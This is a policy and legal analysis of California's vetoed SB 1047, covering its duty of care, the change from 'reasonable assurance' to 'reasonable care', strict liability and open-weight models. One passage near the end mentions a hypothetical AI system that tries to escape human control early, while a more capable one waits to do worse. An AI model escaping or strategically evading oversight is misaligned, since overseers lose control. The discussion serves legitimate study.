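# Legal scholars and policy analysts on the duty of care and liability in California's SB 1047

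## What SB 1047 required and the legal ideas behind it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill meant to reduce the risk that a very large AI model would cause a catastrophe or help someone else cause one. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. The bill would have required companies that train such models to take reasonable care to prevent that outcome, to write down their precautions and follow them, and to hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have sued companies that failed to do so. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, so no court ever interpreted it.

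Much of the argument among legal scholars concerned the phrase "reasonable care". It comes from ordinary accident law, which applied to AI companies before the bill existed.

### From introduction to veto

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a legislation-tracking page, dates the bill's introduction to February 7, 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it in the launch press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, which all represent businesses, opposed it.

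The Senate passed a first version on May 21 by 32 votes to 1. By the end of the summer legislators had amended the text ten times, so commentary from April and September may describe quite different bills. The March text, for instance, centered on a "positive safety determination" that the final text does not contain. In making it, a developer certified under penalty of perjury that it could reasonably exclude certain hazardous capabilities. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for an April 2 hearing, treats that determination as the core of the developer's obligations.

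The largest late change came on August 15, when the Assembly's appropriations committee approved the bill with amendments from Wiener. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the sponsoring groups, writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amendments removed a planned new regulator and the perjury penalty, narrowed the civil penalties, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The amended text appeared on August 19, and a last round of edits followed on August 22.

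The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Press releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office at the time instead gave the counts as 49 to 15 in the Assembly (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and 29 to 9 in the Senate (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to how the bill chose which models to cover. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a company deployed a system and whether the system made critical decisions, and that it lacked a basis in evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Newsom did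 not argue that the bill's duty of care was too vague or its liability too heavy, and the words "reasonable care", "negligence" and "liability" do not appear in the message. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols, wanted clear and enforceable "severe consequences for bad actors", and accepted that California might have to act without Congress.

The closest the veto message comes to criticizing the duty itself is a remark that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. The remark has some merit as a criticism of the paperwork, because every covered model needed a protocol, an audit and an annual statement, whatever its use. It applies less well to the duty of care, which concerned only the risk of catastrophe and would have required little care for a basic function that carried no such risk. The veto is therefore weak evidence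 either way about whether the duty was a good one.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to develop a framework for regulating frontier models, according to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53, a later bill by Wiener.

### Which companies, and which harms

The version that both houses approved is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and its definitions do much of the work. A **covered model** was, to begin with, either of two things:

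- a model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing, at average cloud prices when training began;
- a model that somebody made by fine-tuning a covered model (adjusting it with additional data), using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing.

SB 1047 would have covered a model only if both the number of computing operations used to train it and the cost of that training exceeded set thresholds. From 2027, a state body called the Government Operations Agency would have reset the operations threshold each year, but it could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have been adjusted only for inflation.

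Wiener sorted models by size because average performance rises predictably with training compute, while performance on any particular task is harder to foresee. He estimated for the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the largest models then in existence had used about 10^25 operations, so the bill was aimed at the next generation, whose abilities nobody had yet tested. Newsom's point about small models is still fair, because the bill did not cover a $5 million model trained from scratch on biological data, however dangerous it was.

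A **developer** was the person or company that did the initial training of a covered model, or that fine-tuned one above the second threshold. A firm that only built a product on someone else's model had no duties as a developer. The original developer had duties concerning "derivatives" of its model, which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

The definition of derivatives had an odd gap. Under the fine-tuning clause, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove its safeguards was neither a covered model nor, under that clause, a derivative. The drafters can hardly have intended this, since another clause required developers to guard against unsafe modifications. If such a copy had led to a disaster, the state could still have argued that the original covered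 model had "materially enabled" it, the bill's phrase for a real contribution to harm that someone else does.

**Critical harm** meant any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative caused or materially enabled it:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
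- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill set no number for "mass casualties", and the last item is somewhat open to interpretation. But the required severity is clear enough to exclude cases such as an AI system giving one patient bad medical advice or defaming somebody.

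Three exclusions narrowed the term further. The first removed harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public without the model. In Calvin's example, harm would still count if a model pieced together obscure public virology papers into a method for making a weapon, because only an expert could have done the same. The second removed harm from a model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to do the damage. The third removed harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled.

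### What a developer had to do

Some duties applied before training began. The developer had to protect the model with reasonable cybersecurity, be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy under its control, and adopt a **safety and security protocol**. The protocol was a set of documented procedures for managing the model's risks throughout its life. It had to make compliance a condition of training, operating or possessing the model, or giving outsiders access to it.

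The protocol had to set out protections that, if the developer carried them out successfully, would satisfy its duty "to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It had to be specific enough for a third party to check whether the developer had followed it. It also had to describe how the developer would test the model, how the tests accounted for later modifications by others, and when the developer would order a shutdown. The developer had to follow the protocol as written, put senior staff in charge of it, review it every year and publish a copy, with redactions only for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety.

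The bill would have required each company to write its own plan, taking into account industry practice and guidance from bodies such as the federal AI safety institute. It did not list approved tests or set a numerical limit on risk. If a company's plan was poor, the general duty of care would still have applied.

Before releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

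Other duties continued after release. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance each year. The bill required a senior executive to sign an annual statement to the attorney general and gave the company 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model. It barred retaliation against employees who reported violations or dangers. It also required cloud companies to check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. These last three provisions play little part in the dispute over the duty of care.

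### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

Tort law lets an injured person make whoever is responsible pay for the injury, even if the two have no contract. **Negligence**, its most familiar branch, is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Lawyers usually break it into four parts: a duty of care owed to the victim, a breach of that duty, causation, and actual damage.

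California's general duty of care comes from Civil Code section 1714, an 1872 statute that makes everyone responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. Courts use "ordinary care" and "reasonable care" interchangeably to mean the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation.

In the leading case on the section, James Rowland was a guest in Nancy Christian's apartment when the porcelain handle of a bathroom tap broke in his hand and cut through tendons and a nerve. Rowland said Christian had known for two weeks that the handle was cracked and had told the building's manager, but had not warned him. These facts illustrate the four parts of a negligence claim. Christian owed her guest a duty of ordinary care, and she arguably breached it by neither repairing the handle nor warning him. The broken handle caused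 the wound, and the wound was the damage.

In *Rowland v. Christian*, Peters (1968), writing for the California Supreme Court, held that Christian could not avoid a trial, but did not find her negligent. The court's reasoning applied well beyond injuries from taps. Because section 1714 states the basic rule, courts should make exceptions only where a statute creates them or public policy clearly supports them. In deciding whether to make an exception, judges consider factors such as how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, how heavy a burden the duty would impose, and whether insurance is available.

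Judges decide whether a duty exists, and juries usually decide the rest of a negligence claim. Under the standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the plaintiff must prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was "a substantial factor" in causing the harm. An ordinary negligence claim for damages therefore arises only after someone is harmed. If Christian's guest had turned the tap without injury, he would have had no claim, however careless his host had been.

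**Strict liability** makes people liable for harm even if they took care to prevent it. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3342*, a dog's owner must pay if it bites a visitor who is lawfully in the owner's garden, even if the dog had never bitten anyone and the owner had every reason to think it gentle. The victim still has to prove the bite and the harm it caused, but a good fence and a well-trained dog are not a defense. California courts also apply a form of strict liability to manufacturers. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.*, Traynor (1963) held the maker of a home power tool strictly liable for an injury caused by a defect in it, reasoning that manufacturers should bear the cost of such injuries because the victims are "powerless to protect themselves". Unlike a dog-bite victim, a person injured by a product must also prove that it was defective.

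Negligence and strict liability both normally lead to compensation for the loss. **Punitive damages** are added to punish the defendant and deter others. California's *Civil Code section 3294* allows them only on "clear and convincing evidence" of oppression, fraud or malice, and malice includes despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. A landlord could owe punitive damages if he learns that a heater is leaking carbon monoxide, decides that a repair is too expensive and tells the tenants that an engineer has passed it as safe. A landlord who simply forgot the yearly inspection would owe compensation but probably nothing more. Punitive damages are harder to win against a corporation, because an officer, a director or a managing agent must have had the guilty state of mind.

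SB 1047 would have left all this law in place. Its duties were "cumulative" with those under other law, so section 1714 would have continued to apply to AI developers, as it does without the bill. Legislative staff have since treated the point as settled. Their analysis of AB 316, a bill from the 2025–26 session, describes California's tort system as rooted in section 1714, and their only concern is that defendants might blame the AI system's independence for the harm. It is less clear how far the general duty extends when a third party misuses a model, and the scholars who wrote about SB 1047 did not all agree.

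### The people in the argument

Lawrence Lessig, a professor at Harvard Law School, supported the bill. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at Touro University, also supported it but wanted stricter liability. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, opposed it. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who specializes in technology, had doubts about it. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School approached the subject as a scholar of tort law.

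## From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Until August 2024, a developer's central obligation under the bill was to provide **reasonable assurance** about its model. The phrase appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a June 18 hearing. Before training began, the developer had to adopt a protocol that provided reasonable assurance that it would not produce a covered model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The protocol also had to identify specific tests and test results that would be enough to provide this assurance.

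The bill defined "reasonable assurance" only by saying that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". It did not specify what lower level of certainty a developer needed.

Legislators had already softened the wording once. To be exempt from many of the duties, a developer originally had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. A marked-up summary on the tracking site LegiPlex shows that legislators changed this to "provide reasonable assurance". In June they dropped the exemption altogether.

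### What changed in the text

The table compares the June wording with the final bill that the California Legislature passed in August.

| Subject | June text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Provides reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Sets out protections that would satisfy the duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model |
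| Tests | Specific tests and results sufficient for reasonable assurance that there is no unreasonable risk | A testing procedure that takes reasonable care to evaluate whether there is an unreasonable risk |
| Safeguards before release | Reasonable safeguards to prevent a critical harm | Reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards |
| Ban on release | Applies if there is an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm | Applies if there is an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" one |

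In these duties, "reasonable assurance" applied only to the protocol and its tests. The June text already required only reasonable safeguards. Both versions also addressed "unreasonable" risk, so neither required a developer to build a harmless model.

The two standards still differed in substance, because assurance concerns how confident a developer can be about the result, while care concerns how the developer behaves. Suppose a company plans to test whether its next model could help someone design a pathogen. It will use the best available methods, but its researchers warn that these often miss abilities that emerge after fine-tuning. The company is probably taking reasonable care. But if no available test could provide reasonable assurance, the company could not lawfully have started training under the June text, because it could not have written the required protocol. Under the final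 text it could have started, although it would still have been subject to the ban on release.

The deadline for naming the tests changed too. The June text required the developer to name them before training, whereas the final text required a procedure at that stage and a record of the actual tests before release. Calvin explained that testing can be iterative and that a company cannot always specify it in advance.

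### Anthropic's letter

Many of the August amendments followed a letter from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee, and offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. It objected that protocols had to include enough testing to provide "reasonable assurance" that a system would not cause a catastrophe. That description slightly overstated the requirement, which was for assurance that the model posed no *unreasonable* risk.

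Anthropic's stronger argument came from its own experience. Its leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy of the kind the bill would require, and applying it to a product launch still revealed many ambiguities. The company thought legislators and state agencies might be wrong about which precautions worked.

Anthropic asked for much less enforcement before any harm occurred. It also proposed a new clause under which, if a catastrophe occurred, the quality of the company's protocol would be "a factor in determining whether the developer exercised 'reasonable care'". Companies could write the protocol they thought best, but a company would be more likely to be liable if a defect in its protocol was connected to the catastrophe. Anthropic expected the published protocols to become a record of what companies believed reasonable care involved, and to improve as the dangers became clearer.

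In the letter, Anthropic also explained why a developer should be responsible for what other people do with its model. Unlike a laptop maker, which has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, an AI developer can in principle train a model to refuse. Anthropic therefore accepted that developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

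Anthropic treated reasonable care as the test for liability but did not ask legislators to replace "reasonable assurance" wherever it appeared. The August amendments adopted the reasonable care test throughout the bill.

### The four considerations

In section 22606(b), legislators expanded Anthropic's single factor into four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. All four were "relevant but not conclusive". Anthropic had proposed using its factor only after a catastrophe, but the final list had no such limit.

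A court would have considered the quality of the protocol. It would have counted against the developer if the protocol included no test of whether the model could help with biological weapons, or if its conditions for a shutdown would never be met.

A court would also have considered how faithfully the developer had implemented and followed its protocol. On its own, this factor would favor companies that promised little, because an undemanding plan is easy to follow. Judging the plan's quality reduces that problem, and so does comparing it with other plans. The court would also have considered whether the protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of comparably powerful models, in both quality and implementation.

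The bill made such comparisons easier by requiring companies to publish their protocols. But only a handful of companies train models this large, and they might all neglect the same danger. Each protocol would then be "comparable" to the rest, but a court could still have found all the companies careless, because the bill made no single consideration conclusive.

The remaining consideration was how well and how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm. This could have decided a case where a company had a good protocol and followed it, but didn't look into a worrying test result.

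The list did not rank the considerations or mention cost. Dean Ball objected to this kind of omission in *SB 1047 is Amended*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He pointed out that a precaution against dangerous fine-tuning might make a model perform worse, and that the bill did not address this tradeoff. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, partly answered the objection in *Guide to SB 1047*, where he wrote that reasonable care already involves balancing costs against benefits. Negligence law normally works this way, so a developer could have argued that a safeguard cost too much for the protection it gave. The bill gave no guidance on how a court should weigh that argument.

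### Clarification or weakening

Calvin, writing for one of the sponsors, said the new standard "helps clarify the focus of the bill on testing and risk mitigation" and was the most common standard in tort law. But he also gave a substantive reason for the change, that models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm. Unforeseeable harms make it harder for developers to give reasonable assurance without making it harder for them to take reasonable care. If such harms were the reason for the amendment, the new standard was easier to meet.

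Carissa Véliz, a technology ethicist, listed the change among the ways legislators had damaged the bill. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, quoted her list and agreed with it in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*. He found reasonable care "somewhat weak" and feared that very rich companies would "make mincemeat" of it in court. He acknowledged that he was not a lawyer, and he still wanted the bill to pass. His worry about rich defendants applies just as well to reasonable assurance. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, had warned in May that a failure to provide reasonable assurance would be extremely hard to prove where nobody had yet thought of a better safety strategy.

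Kevin Werbach, a Wharton School professor who writes the Accountable AI newsletter, thought the amendment changed little. In the newsletter's *SB 1047*, he called the two standards "functionally identical", though he conceded that a judge could have read the old one as stronger, and he welcomed the amendment for removing that possibility. Mowshowitz, by contrast, called reasonable care "a more relaxed standard".

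*Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives the most balanced judgment. It concludes that "reasonable assurance" probably demanded more care and more confidence, while "reasonable care" had centuries of precedent behind it, so the change likely meant "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment". The wording of the two standards supports this view, although the loss of rigor was probably modest. The standards differ most when a company has done everything it reasonably can and still does not know whether its model is safe. That could be common in a field without reliable tests, but a court might often have treated such a company leniently under either standard.

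Brookings also replied to critics who said developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. A group of Caltech researchers had called that degree of confidence "virtually impossible". Brookings agreed, but pointed out that the bill had never required it. When the researchers wrote, the text expressly ruled out both full and practical certainty as the standard. Brookings thought the misreading had probably helped get the old standard removed.

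This is a good answer to the claim about proof, but it does not fully defend the old standard. A company could know that it did not have to be certain and still not know how confident it had to be.

### Was the duty too vague?

The move to a familiar legal phrase did not satisfy Ball. One of his main complaints in Hyperdimensional was that the bill required compliance with AI safety standards that "simply do not exist". In a letter to Wiener, members of Congress claimed more specifically that companies would have to follow voluntary guidance that nobody had yet written.

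Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, replied that this was "simply not true". Developers only had to "consider" industry best practices and applicable guidance, some of which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had already begun to supply. Lessig was right about the final text. The objection fits the spring version better, which required developers to implement all "covered guidance" until legislators removed that requirement in June. Even Werbach's second post in Accountable AI still mistakenly describes a requirement to follow "all covered guidance".

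Ball also argued, more carefully, that state guidelines would become rules in practice, whatever their legal status. This is plausible up to a point, since after a disaster a lawyer for the state would ask why a company had ignored official advice. But the company could have defended itself by showing that its own method was at least as good, a defense not normally available to someone who breaks a binding rule.

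Ball also found the phrase "precise instructions" vague, which appears in the cyberattack clause of the definition of critical harm. He wrote that users could trick nearly all existing models into providing such instructions, depending on what "precise" meant, and that courts would have to decide. The bill did leave the word undefined. But instructions counted as a critical harm only if a catastrophic attack followed, and easily found public information was excluded, so the uncertainty about "precise" would have mattered in far fewer cases than Ball's example suggests.

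Ball's most serious charge was that the final bill made a company's protocol only one consideration among several in determining liability. He feared that the result would be "in essence, strict liability". He had understood Anthropic to be proposing that the protocol would largely determine whether a company was liable, though he noted that others disputed this reading. Anthropic's letter partly supports his reading, because its general outline ties liability to a protocol that falls short of best practices. But the clause that Anthropic requested made the protocol's quality only "a factor", which is close to what legislators passed.

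The bill's duty of care was also quite different from strict liability, under which care is no defense. The four considerations all concern evidence that a developer could use to show it had been careful. Weil, who wanted strict liability, criticized the bill for not imposing it. Ball may have been thinking of hindsight. After a catastrophe, a jury might decide that a reasonable company would have taken any precaution the developer had missed. That could happen, but Ball offered no evidence that it would, and juries in ordinary negligence cases face the same temptation.

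By October, Ball's account had shifted. He said on a podcast, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), that whether a company had taken reasonable care would have depended "in large part" on how its safety plan compared with those of its peers. He thought publishing the plans was a good idea and would have helped to clarify the standard. This is hard to reconcile with his fear of strict liability in practice. He still thought it very hard to know what reasonable care meant for rapidly advancing models, and said that nobody knew what "materially enabled" meant.

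Kevin Frazier, a law professor on the same podcast, reported that Wiener had insisted the language was not ambiguous. Frazier disagreed, pointing out that researchers did not know which tests would show whether a model was likely to cause a critical harm.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, had a broader objection. Rinehart (2024), in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, called reasonableness standards "notoriously tricky to define in the law". He illustrated this with a blog comment about the Learned Hand formula, a well-known test for negligence named after an American judge. Under the formula, a person should take a precaution if

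B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. The commenter set L at $100 trillion, as an estimate of the value of the world economy, and P at 10%. Any precaution costing up to $10 trillion would then be reasonable, a result that Rinehart called absurd.

The example is less damaging than it looks. A single precaution rarely removes a whole risk, so its value depends on how much it lowers the probability. The enormous answer also comes mostly from assuming a one-in-ten chance of losing everything, and anyone who believes that should want to spend a great deal on prevention. At the bill's minimum of $500 million in damage, a precaution that lowered the probability by one percentage point would be worth up to $5 million. That is a twentieth of the computing cost of the cheapest from-scratch model the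 bill covered.

The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows the probabilities. If the same precaution lowered the probability by only a thousandth of a percentage point, it would justify spending $5,000. Two honest experts could easily disagree by that much, and a court would have to choose between them.

Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, acknowledged this uncertainty, writing that reasonable care ultimately means whatever judges and juries decide. He defended the standard as better than a government checklist that companies could game, a panel of official experts, or strict liability. Accountable AI similarly argues that a flexible standard suits AI safety because the field has no bright lines. These are good reasons to choose the standard, but it is still vague. A developer could have used the four considerations to decide what evidence to gather, but not to determine whether a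 particular model was safe enough to release.

### The ban on release

The ban on release in section 22603(c) depended only on whether there was "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and did not mention care. It also applied to a company's own use of the model for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance.

An earlier draft contained a similar ban on *training* a model while an unreasonable risk remained. Legislators deleted that ban in June and kept the one on release. In the final text, they narrowed the release ban by changing "can" to "will" and adding "materially", but they did not add "reasonable care" to it, although they added it to the surrounding clauses.

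Suppose a developer tests a model thoroughly, adopts every sensible safeguard and releases it. A year later, researchers discover a dangerous ability that no test available at release could have detected. The developer took reasonable care, but it might still have violated section 22603(c), depending on how a court read "unreasonable risk".

If the phrase described the model's actual condition, the developer broke the rule even though it took care. The duty would then resemble the liability of the power-tool maker in *Greenman*, which depended on the condition of the product. Courts often assume that a legislature had a reason for using a phrase in one clause and omitting it from the next, which supports the stricter reading. Section 22606(b) also supports it, because it offered its four considerations only for deciding whether a developer "exercised reasonable care".

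If "unreasonable risk" instead means a risk that a sensible developer would not have taken with the knowledge available at the time, the developer in the example did nothing wrong. Negligence law commonly uses the phrase this way. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which defends the bill, leans toward this reading by defining an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". But this definition does not specify whether the reasonable person knows only what the developer could have known.

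Even on the milder reading, section 22603(c) would have made it explicit that a developer who took reasonable care over safeguards, but found that none worked well enough, had to hold the model back. Ordinary negligence law might lead to the same result by treating the release itself as careless, so on this reading the clause mainly removed doubt. The milder reading seems somewhat more likely because the phrase is so closely tied to negligence, but the omission of "care" would have given the state a respectable argument for the stricter one.

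The commentators who noticed the clause did not discuss this problem. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives it a separate entry, and Mowshowitz restates it in one line. Elsewhere in his guide, he writes that a developer with an adequate protocol could violate the bill only by failing to take reasonable care or to follow its own procedures, which overlooks the stricter reading. Ball's post on the amended bill does not mention the clause, which would have supported his fear of strict liability better than the duty of care he quoted.

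## How the duty compared with ordinary tort law

Members of Congress objected that SB 1047 would make AI developers liable for other people's misuse of their models. Lessig, writing in The Nation on August 30, 2024, replied that the duty was hardly new. He argued that no American industry may release a product that creates unreasonable risks of critical harm unless a legislature has specifically exempted it, and that tort law would require AI developers to take reasonable care with or without the bill. The bill codified important parts of that duty for the gravest harms.

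Lessig also considered software licenses, which developers have long used to disclaim liability. He thought these disclaimers might make sense for ordinary economic losses, but that tort law "is not bound by software licenses". A license is an agreement, so it cannot take away the rights of someone who never accepted it. If an attacker uses an AI model to black out a city, for example, a hospital that loses power has not agreed to the model's license.

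Lessig was right about the general point, and Dean Ball, who opposed the bill, later agreed. In his 2025 Hyperdimensional essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, Ball concluded that AI is not exempt from liability just because no legislature has acted. But if the duty already existed, it is fair to ask what the bill would have added.

### What the bill would have added

The bill would have removed a serious doubt about whether developers owe a duty of care to people harmed when others misuse their models. In an ordinary negligence case, a judge can end the claim by ruling that the defendant owed the victim no such duty. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that courts generally do not require people to prevent harm by third parties. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that their customers hold driver's licenses. Choi also notes exceptions, such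 as cases where the defendant increased the danger.

That example comes from Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation. He considers it indefensible to say that developers owe nothing when they foreseeably enable misuse, but he accepts that the extent of their liability is unclear. Lessig does not address this uncertainty when he appeals to the duty "that everyone else bears". SB 1047 would have settled this question for critical harms, because its duty expressly covered harm that a model "materially enabled".

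Section 22606(c) of the bill would also have voided any contract term that waived liability for violating the bill, or that shifted this liability to someone else in exchange for access to a model. For example, a developer could not have required a start-up using its model to reimburse it if the state won a judgment against the developer. The clause covered only liability under the bill, so it would not have changed the effect of ordinary disclaimers between a developer and its customers.

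The same section would have let a court hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would have frustrated recovery. So a developer could not safely have avoided liability by putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary with no money.

A less noticed clause required developers, before releasing a model, to take reasonable care to ensure that people could accurately trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to it. Negligence law does not generally require companies to make it easier for victims to sue them, but without such a requirement, the victims of a cyberattack may not know which model the attacker used.

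Victims would have kept their own negligence claims under sections 22606(e) and 22608, and might have used a violation of the bill as evidence. Choi explains that under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety statute, such as a traffic law, can itself establish carelessness. This could have helped a victim whose attacker used a model with no safety and security protocol. It would have helped less where the developer's statutory duty was only to take reasonable care, because the victim would still have had to prove carelessness.

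### Computers, laptops and other people's crimes

Ball began his Hyperdimensional post on the amended bill by imagining that in 1984, when Apple launched the Macintosh, legislators had made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm anyone caused with a computer. He thought the computing industry would be worse today if they had, and that supporters of SB 1047 knew it.

Ball's hypothetical law is much harsher than the bill. It would make a manufacturer liable no matter how careful it had been or how little its machine had contributed to the harm. SB 1047 required the state to prove a violation and limited the duty to catastrophic harm that the model had caused or materially enabled. As Lessig put it, downstream misuse alone was not enough to make the developer liable.

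Anthropic, by contrast, argued that AI developers can train their products to refuse a terrorist, while laptop makers cannot. It saw the bill as mostly "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law" to account for this difference, and accepted that a developer could share liability for a catastrophe that someone else had partly caused.

The distinction is persuasive when a company runs the model on its own servers, where it can monitor requests and cut off a suspicious customer. The manufacturer of a 1984 computer could do none of this after the sale.

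Ball conceded that his analogy might fail and that AI might turn out to be nothing like the computer. If models became dangerous enough, he wrote, something like the amended bill would be among the "lightest touch ways" of responding. In August 2024 he did not think they had reached that point, and he wanted legislation to wait for known facts. His disagreement with Anthropic was therefore partly about timing.

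Evidence has since favored the bill's supporters. Ramakrishnan cites OpenAI's report in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic's decision to delay the public release of a model because of its hacking ability. Ball had promised to update his views if such evidence appeared. By July 2025, he and Ramakrishnan were writing together that a chief task of frontier AI regulation was to help policymakers and the public understand the risks.

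### Open models

Anthropic's distinction is weaker for an open model, whose developer publishes the numerical weights that determine its behavior. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model privately and train it to stop refusing.

Mark Lemley raised this problem in the Stanford Law School interview *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*. He said it was essentially impossible for companies that release open code to track later changes and ensure that an "off switch" still worked. He was not sure that the bill's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Ball went further in Hyperdimensional. He feared that the liability rules would make open models at the future frontier "challenging, if not impossible". He thought open-source software had succeeded partly because of broad liability waivers.

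A developer needed to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, as Lessig pointed out, so the worry about the off switch was misplaced. Later changes to a model did pose a problem, because the duty to take reasonable care over safeguards extended to derivatives, and the text did not limit it to those the developer controlled. Before publishing a model's weights, a careful developer would have had to consider what strangers could do with the model after removing its safeguards. If that created an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, the developer could not have published the weights.

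Ball was therefore right that the duty would weigh more heavily on open models, but Weil thought it should. He argued that a developer should restrict access to its model unless it can be confident that the model could not do enormous damage in the wrong hands.

The "materially enabled" test offered some protection, but a developer could not have defended itself by arguing that attackers could get the same help from a competitor. The exclusion for public information applied only to information available from sources other than covered models and their derivatives. Without that qualification, the first company to publish a dangerous model would have made it easier for every later company to avoid responsibility.

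A developer could still have argued that an open release was worth the risk. Ramakrishnan points out that open weights let independent researchers study models closely, and that a model good at finding security flaws might help defenders more than attackers. A court applying a reasonable care standard can consider such benefits.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil welcomed the bill in May 2024 but thought it rested on the wrong kind of liability. He argued that nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. A rule based on precautions works when courts can identify what a company should have done. If the necessary precaution does not yet exist, a company can follow standard industry practice, cause a disaster and owe nothing. It also has little financial reason to discover that precaution.

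Under strict liability, the company would pay for the harm whether or not anyone could identify its mistake, so it would gain from any method of reducing the danger, including one that no regulator had thought of. Weil answered the objection about innovation by arguing that an AI system that creates more value than harm should remain profitable after its developer has paid for the harm.

Weil found a legal basis for strict liability in the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which courts apply to activities such as blasting, crop dusting and hazardous waste disposal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, sets two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Weil thought that training a model with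 more than 10^26 operations clearly met the second condition. He thought it was hard to deny that a system met the first if it could plausibly cause more than $500 million of damage and nobody knew how to make it safe.

Even strict liability deters too little if a disaster would cost more than the company owns. Weil called these risks uninsurable and proposed that courts award punitive damages for them when a smaller accident reveals the danger. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same argument using the example of an AI system that tries to escape human control too early and does limited harm, when a more capable system might have waited and done far worse.

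Suppose a company releases a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected cost is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

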